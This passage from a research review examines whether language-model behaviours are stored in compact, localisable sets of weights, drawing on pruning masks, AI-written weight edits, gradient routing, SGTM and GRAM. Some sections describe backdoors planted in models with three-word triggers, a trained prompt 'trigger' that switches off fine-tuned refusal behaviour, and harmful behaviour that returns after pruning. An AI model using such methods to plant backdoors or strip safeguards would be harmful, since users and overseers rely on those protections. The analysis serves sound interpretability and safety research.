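He and colleagues also report that the masks for RoBERTa-base concentrate in LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream. This must mean that the masks select an unusually large share of the LayerNorm parameters, not that most of the selected weights are there. RoBERTa-base has only about 38,000 LayerNorm parameters, less than 5% of the 850,000 or more weights that a 1% mask selects. A large share in every mask would by itself create some overlap between tasks. If two masks both included every LayerNorm parameter and shared no other weights, their Jaccard overlap would be about 2%.

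Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, found much larger overlaps with a different method. They gave the same text to two related models, such as the general and maths versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and measured how much each channel's activation differed between them. A channel is one output of a matrix and depends on one row of its weights. For each combination of language and subject, they selected the 1% of channels with the largest average difference. The table gives the share of channels that two selections have in common, which would be 1% by chance.

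| | English maths | Arabic maths | English science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic maths | 25% | | |
| English science | 68% | 31% | |
| Arabic science | 21% | 81% | 27% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the channels for different abilities are naturally disentangled. The table supports this for languages but not for subjects. Two-thirds of the channels selected for English maths are also selected for English science, so the selection seems to reflect English text more than mathematics. Even the overlaps between languages are more than 20 times what chance would give.

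The researchers then transferred only the selected rows from one model to another to restore abilities that fine-tuning had damaged. They followed each transfer with a short round of training on all the weights, and this worked better than fine-tuning alone. The result shows that the selected rows are a useful starting point, but it doesn't show that they would be sufficient without the extra training.

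When Jin and colleagues selected the channels whose *weights* differed most between the two models, only 4% to 6% of them were also among the channels selected by activation. This overlap between two methods on the same pair of models was smaller than the overlap between the channels that one method selected for Arabic science and for English maths. Low overlap between masks from different papers is therefore hardly evidence that the tasks use different weights.

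### Separate modules or an unstable search?

Even when the method stays the same, the weights found on two tasks may overlap little because the tasks use different weights or because the search picks different weights each time it runs.

Suppose a task depends on a pool of 200,000 weights, and any 10,000 of them make a successful mask. Each search picks 5% of the pool roughly at random, so two masks for the task share about 5% of their weights. A mask for a second task that depends on the same pool will also share about 5% with the first. A researcher who compared only the two tasks' masks might report two separate modules, although the tasks use the same weights. A penalty on mask size makes this mistake more likely, because it discourages the search from keeping interchangeable weights.

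Researchers can separate the two explanations by repeating the search on the same task and using the overlap between repeats as a ceiling. If the weights found in repeat searches overlap by 80% and those found for different tasks overlap by 5%, the tasks probably use different weights. If the repeats also overlap by only 5%, the comparison between tasks can't be used to judge whether the model is modular.

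How to repeat a localisation depends on the method. A trained mask needs new random starting values. A mask for grafting also needs a new fine-tuning run, because it can select only from the changes made in one run. An attribution score such as SNIP is the same every time on the same data, so researchers have to draw a new sample of prompts rather than change the random seed. A simple way to do this is to split the prompts in half and compute a mask from each half.

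The sentiment tasks in He and colleagues' study are close to such a repeat, since two of them, SST-2 and MR, both consist of sentences from film reviews. Their higher overlap suggests the search isn't picking weights at random. But the tasks are still different, so their overlap can't serve as the ceiling for judging the other pairs. Hassani and colleagues' search for sycophancy did give the same result on every repeat, but a choice among whole components is easier to reproduce than one among millions of weights.

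Even a stable mask may be only one of several that would work, so it also helps to test the mask found on one task on other tasks. Orgad and colleagues' masks for Llama overlapped little but could damage the same ability. Panigrahi and colleagues' grafts also overlapped little, but most had narrow effects, which are better evidence of separation than the low overlap.

### Edits written for one benchmark

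In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of two models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B, to improve their scores on one benchmark at a time. GPT-6 Astra could run the model being edited 50 times per search, often on hundreds of questions at once, but never saw the test questions. In six of the 16 searches, it found no edit it could confirm and kept the original weights.

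The researchers then tested four of the edited models on other benchmarks. The table gives the changes in percentage points. MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, IFEval measures instruction following, and SciBench and GPQA Diamond contain science questions.

| Model and benchmark of the edit | Weights changed | Same benchmark | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, MATH-500 | 1,023 | +29.5 | SciBench +20.1, IFEval +12.2, GPQA +3.0 |
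| 0.8B, IFEval | 258,128 | +36.7 | MATH-500 +13.1, SciBench +1.9 |
| 9B, IFEval | 4,096 | +1.8 | SciBench +3.3 |
| 9B, SciBench | 24,576 | +3.0 | IFEval +2.2 |

Not every edit helped on other tasks. The maths edit left scores on SciCode, a programming benchmark, at zero, and Hu and colleagues report that some edits lowered scores elsewhere. For GPQA, the editor deleted one attention head of the small model by zeroing its 262,144 output weights, which raised the score by 4.4 points. The researchers didn't test this edit on other benchmarks.

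The maths edit raised the SciBench score to 21.5%. With an edit made for SciBench, which changed 787,456 weights, the small model reached only 18.5%. The maths edit probably helped because the model often failed to finish its answers on both benchmarks, and finishing them improves scores on many benchmarks, whatever their subject. In the first test batch, 111 of the small model's 128 answers hit the length limit, often because the model kept expressing doubt about its own work. The editor built a direction $u$ that contrasts words such as "Wait" and "Maybe" with words such as "Therefore" and "Next". It then subtracted $u$ from what neuron 507 of the last MLP writes into the residual stream, which made the model less likely to express doubt again whenever that neuron was active.

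The transfer shows that the tasks share a failure that one small change can correct, but the controls suggest that they don't share a compact mechanism in the original model. On 48 practice questions, the original model got 6 right and the edited model got 20. Deleting neuron 507 gave 4, so the original neuron was neither causing the loops nor doing much to prevent them. The editor had apparently found a neuron that is active at useful moments and given it a new output. Subtracting a random direction of the same length gave 10 right answers and reversing $u$ gave none, so the direction of the edit mattered.

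Hu and colleagues ran the maths search three times, and all three edits changed the down projection of the last block, but not the same weights within it. One edit changed a single column and gained 29.5 points. Another changed about 1.0 million weights and gained 5.0 points, and the third changed about 2.0 million, over half of the matrix, and gained 27.3 points. The number of weights changed therefore didn't predict the gain.

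Sato (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology*, found a similar pattern with another editor, Claude Opus 5.5, and another set of problems. Four edits of the same small model changed between 1,019 weights and 51.9 million. All four changed the last block's down projection, and three changed nothing else. Correct final answers rose from 64 to 100 out of 600, counting those in the wrong format. In 36 of the 64 pairs of responses where only the edited model was right, the original had computed the correct value but never submitted it.

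This agreement could mean that the tendency to keep recalculating depends on the last down projection. But that matrix is also a convenient one to edit, because no later block can alter its output, which makes its effect on the next word easy to calculate from the weights.

Some components also recur between benchmarks. In the small model, the editor changed attention head 7 of layer 15 for IFEval, SciBench and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but discarded the MMLU-Pro edit. In the larger model, the editor deleted one head for GPQA and multiplied the same head's output by 2.5 for SciCode. Such heads may affect many tasks, but it is hard to assign a single function to a head when removing it seems to help on one task and amplifying it seems to help on another. Recurrence is also more likely because only some of the layers have ordinary attention heads and a single editor made all the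 edits.

### A robot that misreads its instruction

The clearest comparison of where to edit a model comes from robotics. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) studied $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. When told to put "the cube then the banana in the bowl", it usually picked up the cube and dropped it before reaching the bowl. It did much better when the wording put "in the bowl" directly after "the cube", so it already had the skill, and the failure came from how it processed the instruction.

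To repair this, Abbas and Seraj calculated how the better wording changes what each layer of the model's language part adds to the residual stream. They then changed the down projections so that the original wording would have the same effect:

$$\Delta W = K^\top (KK^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} V.$$

Each row of $K$ is an input to a down projection under the original wording, and the matching row of $V$ is the change the researchers want in its output. With a small $\lambda$, which keeps the calculation stable, the formula gives roughly the smallest $\Delta W$ that maps each row of $K$ to its matching row of $V$.

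The paper describes a full edit and a smaller one called the 0.16% variant. The 0.16% measures the data needed to store the change compactly, about 5.3 million numbers. When applied to the model, the variant changes 248 million weights, or 7.4% of the total, and the full edit changes 13.4%. Neither edit is limited to a small set of weights in the sense used in the pruning studies. The researchers also tested the two edits differently.

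| Test | 0.16% variant | Full edit |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, successes in 128 new runs | 19 before, 102 after | 27 before, 106 after |
| Same task, both edits on 64 further runs (5 successes unedited) | 41 | 55 |
| 15 other tasks | not tested | 2 improved, 13 showed no significant difference |

A random change of the same size as the full edit had no detectable benefit. The full edit raised success at picking up a pair of glasses from 22 to 44 of 64 runs, and at putting the cube to the left of the bowl from 8 to 36. Success at putting the cube to the *right* of the bowl stayed at zero, so the edit didn't improve how the model handles spatial words in general. Abbas and Seraj suspect that it strengthens the link between a destination and the object the robot is holding, but they haven't tested this.

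The results on the other 13 tasks are fairly weak evidence that the edit is specific. On five of them, the unedited robot succeeded in at most 3 of 32 runs, so the edit could hardly have made it worse. With 32 pairs of runs, a comparison can reliably detect only a change of at least about 27 percentage points, partly because repeating a run with the same weights often gives a different result.

The researchers also put the same correction into later parts of the model. Without it, the robot succeeded in 5 of 64 runs on the original task. It succeeded in 55 with the correction in the language part, 20 with it in the network that plans movements, and none with it in the final layer, which outputs the movement commands. A Claude Opus session working on its own wrote a different edit for that final layer. This edit changes the gripper command only when the robot is about to let go too early,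 and it raised successes to 30. Of the three edits that helped on the original task, only the one to the language part also helped on the glasses and left-of-bowl tasks.

The gripper edit was the smallest successful edit, changing just 1,024 weights, but it didn't transfer. This makes sense if it only suppressed the wrong decision at the last step, while the much larger edit corrected the reading that led to that decision. Transfer to related tasks can therefore help distinguish weights where an error starts from weights that only pass it on, which the number of weights can't do.

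The session that wrote the gripper edit was one of seven, each working on a different task without seeing the others' results. Two of them identified the same two neurons in the first layer as detectors of the word "left". This is a small example of the evidence we would expect if the model had a module, because searches on two tasks that need the same information found the same neurons.

### Removing one backdoor from several

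If several behaviours share a mechanism, removing one should weaken the others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight backdoors in each of six models. Each backdoor had its own trigger of three unusual words. Two made the model switch to French or German, two made its text positive or negative, two made it write in capitals or lower case, and two made it write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then trained the model to ignore one trigger and measured how often the other seven still worked.

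Removing one backdoor often disabled others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on ordinary text without triggers had no such effect, so the model wasn't simply forgetting. In every model, the backdoors with fixed sentences mostly survived the removal of other backdoors, although removing them weakened some of the others.

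The results suggest that the backdoors share something, but it might be how the model responds to their triggers. All the triggers have the same form, so training may have taught the model to ignore any odd group of three words, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. The fixed sentences survived even though their triggers have the same form too, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Testing triggers of different lengths and kinds would help to settle the question.

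Bouger and colleagues also measured how far the removal training moved the activations of each attention head and MLP. Removing one backdoor suppressed another mainly when it moved these activations by about as much as removing the other backdoor directly did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between the two sets of movements had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the other backdoor's remaining success.

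This correlation is less informative than it seems. The researchers measured activations on prompts that contain the trigger, and once a backdoor stops working, the activations that produce its output will change no matter how the training disabled it. The measure also records how far each component moved but not in which direction, so two removals could work differently and still have similar measurements. Because the training could change every weight, the experiment also doesn't show that the shared part is small.

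### The same weights in other models

Jin and colleagues report that the channels for an ability stay largely the same across models fine-tuned from one pretrained model. In Qwen2.5-7B, they compared the channels that differ between the maths and general versions with those that differ between the coding and general versions, and found considerable overlap for the same language and subject. They found the same in Llama-2-13B. But the two pairs in each comparison share a model. A channel that is unusually active in the general version will differ strongly in both pairs, whatever the other two models learned. Two pairs with no shared model would be a better test.

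Similar functions seem to recur across models of different sizes or families more reliably than their locations do. For Qwen3.5-9B, the instruction-following edit made by Hu and colleagues' editor also led to shorter answers. In 1,920 practice answers, the number that hit the length limit fell from 58 to 2, and the total length fell by about 30%. But this edit changed a neuron in layer 16, whereas the small model's maths edit was in the last layer. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, even the kind of component changed, from value projections in dense models to experts in mixture-of-experts models. If different models do have a module for the same job, its location in one is a poor guide to its location in another.

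## Whether training makes a behaviour compact

How developers train a model may affect whether a behaviour depends on a small set of weights. In OLMo-3, harmful answers became easier to separate as alignment training went on, but that comparison couldn't isolate the cause. Other researchers have chosen a location in advance, trained a model to use it, and measured the downsides. Their results give a standard for judging what ordinary training does.

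### Choosing which weights learn

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restrict this by multiplying parts of the gradient by numbers that depend on the example. Training normally finds out how the loss $L$ depends on the output $v$ of one part of the network by working backwards from the parts $u$ that use it. Gradient routing adds a factor $\alpha$ to each connection:

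$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection for that example. The forward computation stays the same, so the whole network still contributes to the prediction, but the example updates only the chosen part.

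In one test, the researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next word was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 to every entry of the residual stream except the first. After training, that entry was most closely aligned with "California", but it was also aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", for which the researchers hadn't blocked any gradients. Adding a number to this entry made the model write about California.

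Cloud and colleagues call this "absorption" of related material. It suggests that in ordinary training too, once some knowledge is stored in one part of the network, related knowledge tends to end up there without being directed there.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), and used it to confine biology to a chosen part of a model trained on Wikipedia. In each of the model's 16 blocks, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. Given the model's dimensions, this comes to about 4.2 million weights, or 1.7% of the total. Training then treated three groups of articles differently:

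- For articles labelled as biology, the whole model made the predictions, but training set the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero. Only the reserved weights learned.
- For a random 10% of the other articles, training set the reserved weights to zero during the prediction. The rest of the model therefore learned to work without them.
- For the remaining articles, training proceeded as usual and could change any weight.

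At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero to remove the biology.

SGTM differs from the earlier version mainly in that it masks the gradients of weights, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations. Masking the gradient at a neuron doesn't change the gradient of its down-projection weights, which is the neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient at the MLP's output. In the earlier version, the down projections could therefore still learn from the target text, as could attention's output projections. Masking activation gradients also disturbs what earlier layers learn, because their gradients pass through the same activations.

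To show how removal affects performance, Shilov and colleagues calculated how much computing power an ordinary training run would need to reach the same loss. They compared SGTM with two filters that delete articles before training. The weak filter deletes only articles on biology, and the strict one also deletes those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. In the table, 100% means the model is as good as the ordinary one.

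| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM, after removal | 1% | 62% | 95% |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. Its performance on general subjects fell by the equivalent of about 5% of the training compute. The filtered models score above 100% on general subjects because they trained on more text about other subjects in place of the biology.

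The larger drawback is that, even before the reserved weights were removed, the model did only as well on biology as an ordinary model after 15% of the training compute. So SGTM put much less knowledge of biology into 1.7% of the weights than an ordinary model gains from full training.

This figure rose to 70% in a looser setting that reserved 256 neurons per block and let biology text update the embeddings and all the MLP down projections. After the removal, the model's knowledge of biology was equivalent to training with 12% of the compute instead of 1%. In these experiments, the model learned biology well only when the knowledge could spread into shared weights, and some of it then survived the removal.

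### Missing labels and relearning

Filters fail when they miss part of the target text. To see how SGTM copes with this, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, leaving some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. They measured leakage:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}.$$

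When a fifth of the Spanish tokens (144 million) were unlabelled, the model after removal was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage of about 0.7%. A filter's leakage would be 100% by definition, since an ordinary model learns from whatever the filter misses.

Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although that range is too small for us to infer much about current models.

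The low leakage is further evidence of absorption. When Shilov and colleagues gave a trained model unlabelled Spanish text without masking, the gradients were much larger, relative to weight size, in the reserved weights than in the general weights. But the general weights received only slightly smaller updates from Spanish than from English, so gradient size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into them. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates also matters.

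To test whether removal had only hidden the Wikipedia model's knowledge of biology, they also fine-tuned the model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it matched the ordinary model on biology. This took 350 steps, or about 92 million biology tokens, the same as for the strictly filtered model. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that corrupts a finished model's internal representations of a subject, needed only 50 steps.

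We would expect slow relearning if the reserved weights were a source of the knowledge and not just a relay. The evidence is imperfect because the SGTM model at first recovered faster than a weakly filtered model with similar general knowledge, so some of the biology must have been easy to bring back. Still, its slow relearning contrasts sharply with Orgad and colleagues' pruned models, which recovered much of their harmful behaviour after 30 examples. SGTM had prevented the general weights from acquiring much of the knowledge.

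### Removable modules in larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small group of neurons to every MLP for each sensitive subject. During training on virology text, for example, GRAM updates the virology neurons more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes entirely.

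A model with 800 million parameters had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of its subject almost as well as never training on that subject, and fine-tuning on the subject afterwards didn't easily bring the knowledge back. The modules also worked together, as the model did as well on virology with all four switched on as with the virology module alone.

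Roland and colleagues also found absorption when they hid the labels of half the training data and kept all the modules active on the unlabelled text. The module for a text's subject learned far more from it than the other modules did, and deleting modules removed more of a subject than filtering did.

The same study suggests that gradient masks aren't essential for this kind of separation. When all the data had labels, training a model on filtered data and then adding each subject as a LoRA adapter worked about as well. But the adapters interfered with each other when several were active at once, and they did worse than GRAM when half the labels were missing.

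Both studies measure how well models predict text about a subject, which may not reflect what the models can do with their knowledge of it. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Biology and Spanish have distinctive vocabularies, so they may be easier to isolate than a habit such as flattery, which can appear in any conversation.

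### Compressing what fine-tuning adds

Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, tried to concentrate behaviours rather than subjects. As in grafting, a mask $M$ selects which of the fine-tuning changes, $\Delta W$, to add to the base model:

$$W = W_{\text{base}} + M \odot \Delta W, \qquad M_{jk} = m_{\text{in},j}\, m_{\text{out},k},$$

where every $m$ is 0 or 1. One list of these numbers covers a matrix's input channels and another covers its outputs, so a weight keeps its change only if both of its channels are on. If half the input channels and half the output channels are on, a quarter of the changes remain.

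In each attention layer, a "read" mask selects which entries of the residual stream the changes may use. Separate query, key and value masks select channels inside the heads, and a "write" mask selects which entries the output projection's changes may affect. The MLPs have read, hidden and write masks.

Lin and colleagues reuse the value mask for the output projection, because that projection's inputs are the averaged value channels. Switching off value channel $i$ removes the changes to the value weights that produce the channel and to the output weights that take it as input. Those output weights form a row in their notation and a column in the notation used above. The channel still works as it did in the base model. Because the two projections share this mask, the number of value channels left on is not evidence of which projection matters more.

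The method then looks for the smallest mask that still preserves the behaviour:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\Delta W}\ \sum_i \sigma(\theta_i) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} \le \epsilon.$$

Channel $i$ is on when its adjustable number $\theta_i$ is positive, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The limit $\epsilon$ sets how much worse the model may become at the task. Training keeps adjusting $\Delta W$ at the same time, so the behaviour can move out of channels that are about to turn off.

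Lin and colleagues remove the behaviour without changing the weights, by putting 20 trained vectors in front of the prompt. They train this "trigger" to return the remaining channels to their activations in the base model. The table gives the lowest and highest results across four chat models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

| Behaviour | Share of mask switched off | Base model | Fine-tuned | Compressed | With trigger |
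|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "I don't know" | 38–78% | 0% | 100% | 97.5–100% | 0–1% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 59–84% | 25.5–76.5% | 94–100% | 88.5–98% | 37–74.5% |
| Shakespearean style (0 to 5) | 30–55% | 0.01–0.07 | 0.79–1.75 | 0.26–1.18 | 0.005–0.07 |

Compression preserved the first two behaviours almost completely but lost a good part of the style. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that style is spread more widely through the weights. However, most models had a much tighter loss limit for style than for refusal, which complicates the comparison. The gap remained in Qwen3-0.6B, where the limits were equal, with 41% of the mask off for style and 74% for refusal.

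The trigger's effect on refusal varied a lot between models. In Vicuna-7B, refusals fell from 98% to 74.5%, almost exactly the base model's rate. In Mistral-7B, they fell only to 69%, although the base model refused 25.5%. The trigger could also harm other abilities. In the style test on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it lowered the MMLU score from 55% to 37%.

Lin and colleagues say the remaining changes are necessary for the behaviour by construction, since removing them leaves the base model. But, as with grafts, this doesn't mean they account for most of the computation behind it.

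The compressed set is not tiny either. If a mask switched off 84% of a matrix's input channels and 84% of its output channels, about 2.6% of the changes would remain, which is thousands of times the share of weights that Orgad and colleagues deleted.

The most useful result for judging ordinary training comes from a control experiment in which Lin and colleagues took a DeepSeek model that had learned to refuse through normal fine-tuning, froze its weight changes and trained only the masks. The search stopped with 28% to 34% of the mask off, compared with 81% when the weights could adapt. Normal fine-tuning therefore hadn't put refusal into a few channels, and most of the compactness came from letting the weights adapt during the search.

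This control tests only whether a behaviour is compact when measured in whole channels. A behaviour could depend on a few scattered weights and still need a large channel mask, because keeping a single weight means keeping its row and column on. Panigrahi and colleagues selected individual weights instead, and their tiny grafts worked after normal fine-tuning, though with AdamW they worked only if training also penalised weight changes.

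### What ordinary training changes

Another way to study ordinary training is to compare a model's weights before and after it. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) did this for two stages in training reasoning models. In mid-training, a model reads billions of tokens of high-quality text on subjects such as mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct answers. Mid-training changed over 90% of the weights, while reinforcement learning changed only about 5%, mostly in its first 200 to 400 steps.

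Much of a model's reasoning skill must come from mid-training, so it would be wrong to say that reinforcement learning stores reasoning in 5% of the weights. Runwal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the weights in the same pattern whether or not mid-training had come first. But without mid-training, most models improved much less, and their scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, stayed near zero. Reinforcement learning also left the models' internal representations almost unchanged, which supports the same conclusion.

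Changing 5% of the weights is also a large change by the standards of the pruning studies. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it would be 400 million weights, some of which may have changed without affecting any answer. Ranking the matrices by how much they changed wouldn't solve this problem, as Lelle's backdoored adapters showed.

The direction of a change may be more informative than its size. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) compares three medical models with the general models they were fine-tuned from. It reports that fine-tuning mainly wrote new directions into the MLPs, while in the attention heads it amplified existing ones. If so, the MLPs would add something new to the residual stream, and the heads would do more of what they already did. This would fit the roles that Weng and colleagues give attention and MLPs in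 refusal.

However, strengthening an existing attention direction could change an answer as much as adding a new one elsewhere, so the medical skill isn't necessarily in the MLPs. The changes also mattered more in some models than in others. When Tanwar and colleagues removed the directions that fine-tuning had added or strengthened, average accuracy on medical questions fell from 72% to 25% in Llama, but only from 80% to 74% in Qwen and by less than one percentage point in Phi.

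Tanwar and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning affects only a small part of a model, partly because the weights before and after it have a very high cosine similarity. This is weak evidence of compactness, because the similarity is high whenever the total change is small, even if that change is spread over the whole model. For example, if fine-tuning moved every weight by 1% of its size, up or down at random, the cosine similarity would still be about 0.99995.

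Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, similarly conclude that fine-tuning gives existing neurons a new function rather than building new structure. If so, changing a small set of weights may produce the behaviour only because pretraining had already put most of what it needs in place.

### From built locations to found ones

SGTM and GRAM show that a language model can store much of its knowledge of a subject in a small set of weights, and that deleting those weights can leave the rest of the model working. The compact storage that some pruning results seem to reveal is therefore possible. But ordinary models aren't trained the way these were. Labels determined which weights could learn from the target text, and training also prepared the general weights to work without the reserved ones. Lin and colleagues penalised every open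 channel in their models, and the search for a small mask soon stalled when the weights weren't trained further.

Absorption is the best reason to think that ordinary training might make a behaviour somewhat compact. If related knowledge tends to gather where some of it already is, a small accidental concentration could grow. In the experiments, though, labelled examples created the first concentration. Without them, absorption might start in several places and leave the model with several partial copies of a behaviour instead of a single module.

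Showing that compact storage is possible is therefore not evidence that it is common. A small mask found in an ordinary model still has to pass the same tests as the built modules, most importantly slow relearning after deletion. Orgad and colleagues' masks for harmful answers, the smallest discussed here, fail the relearning test.
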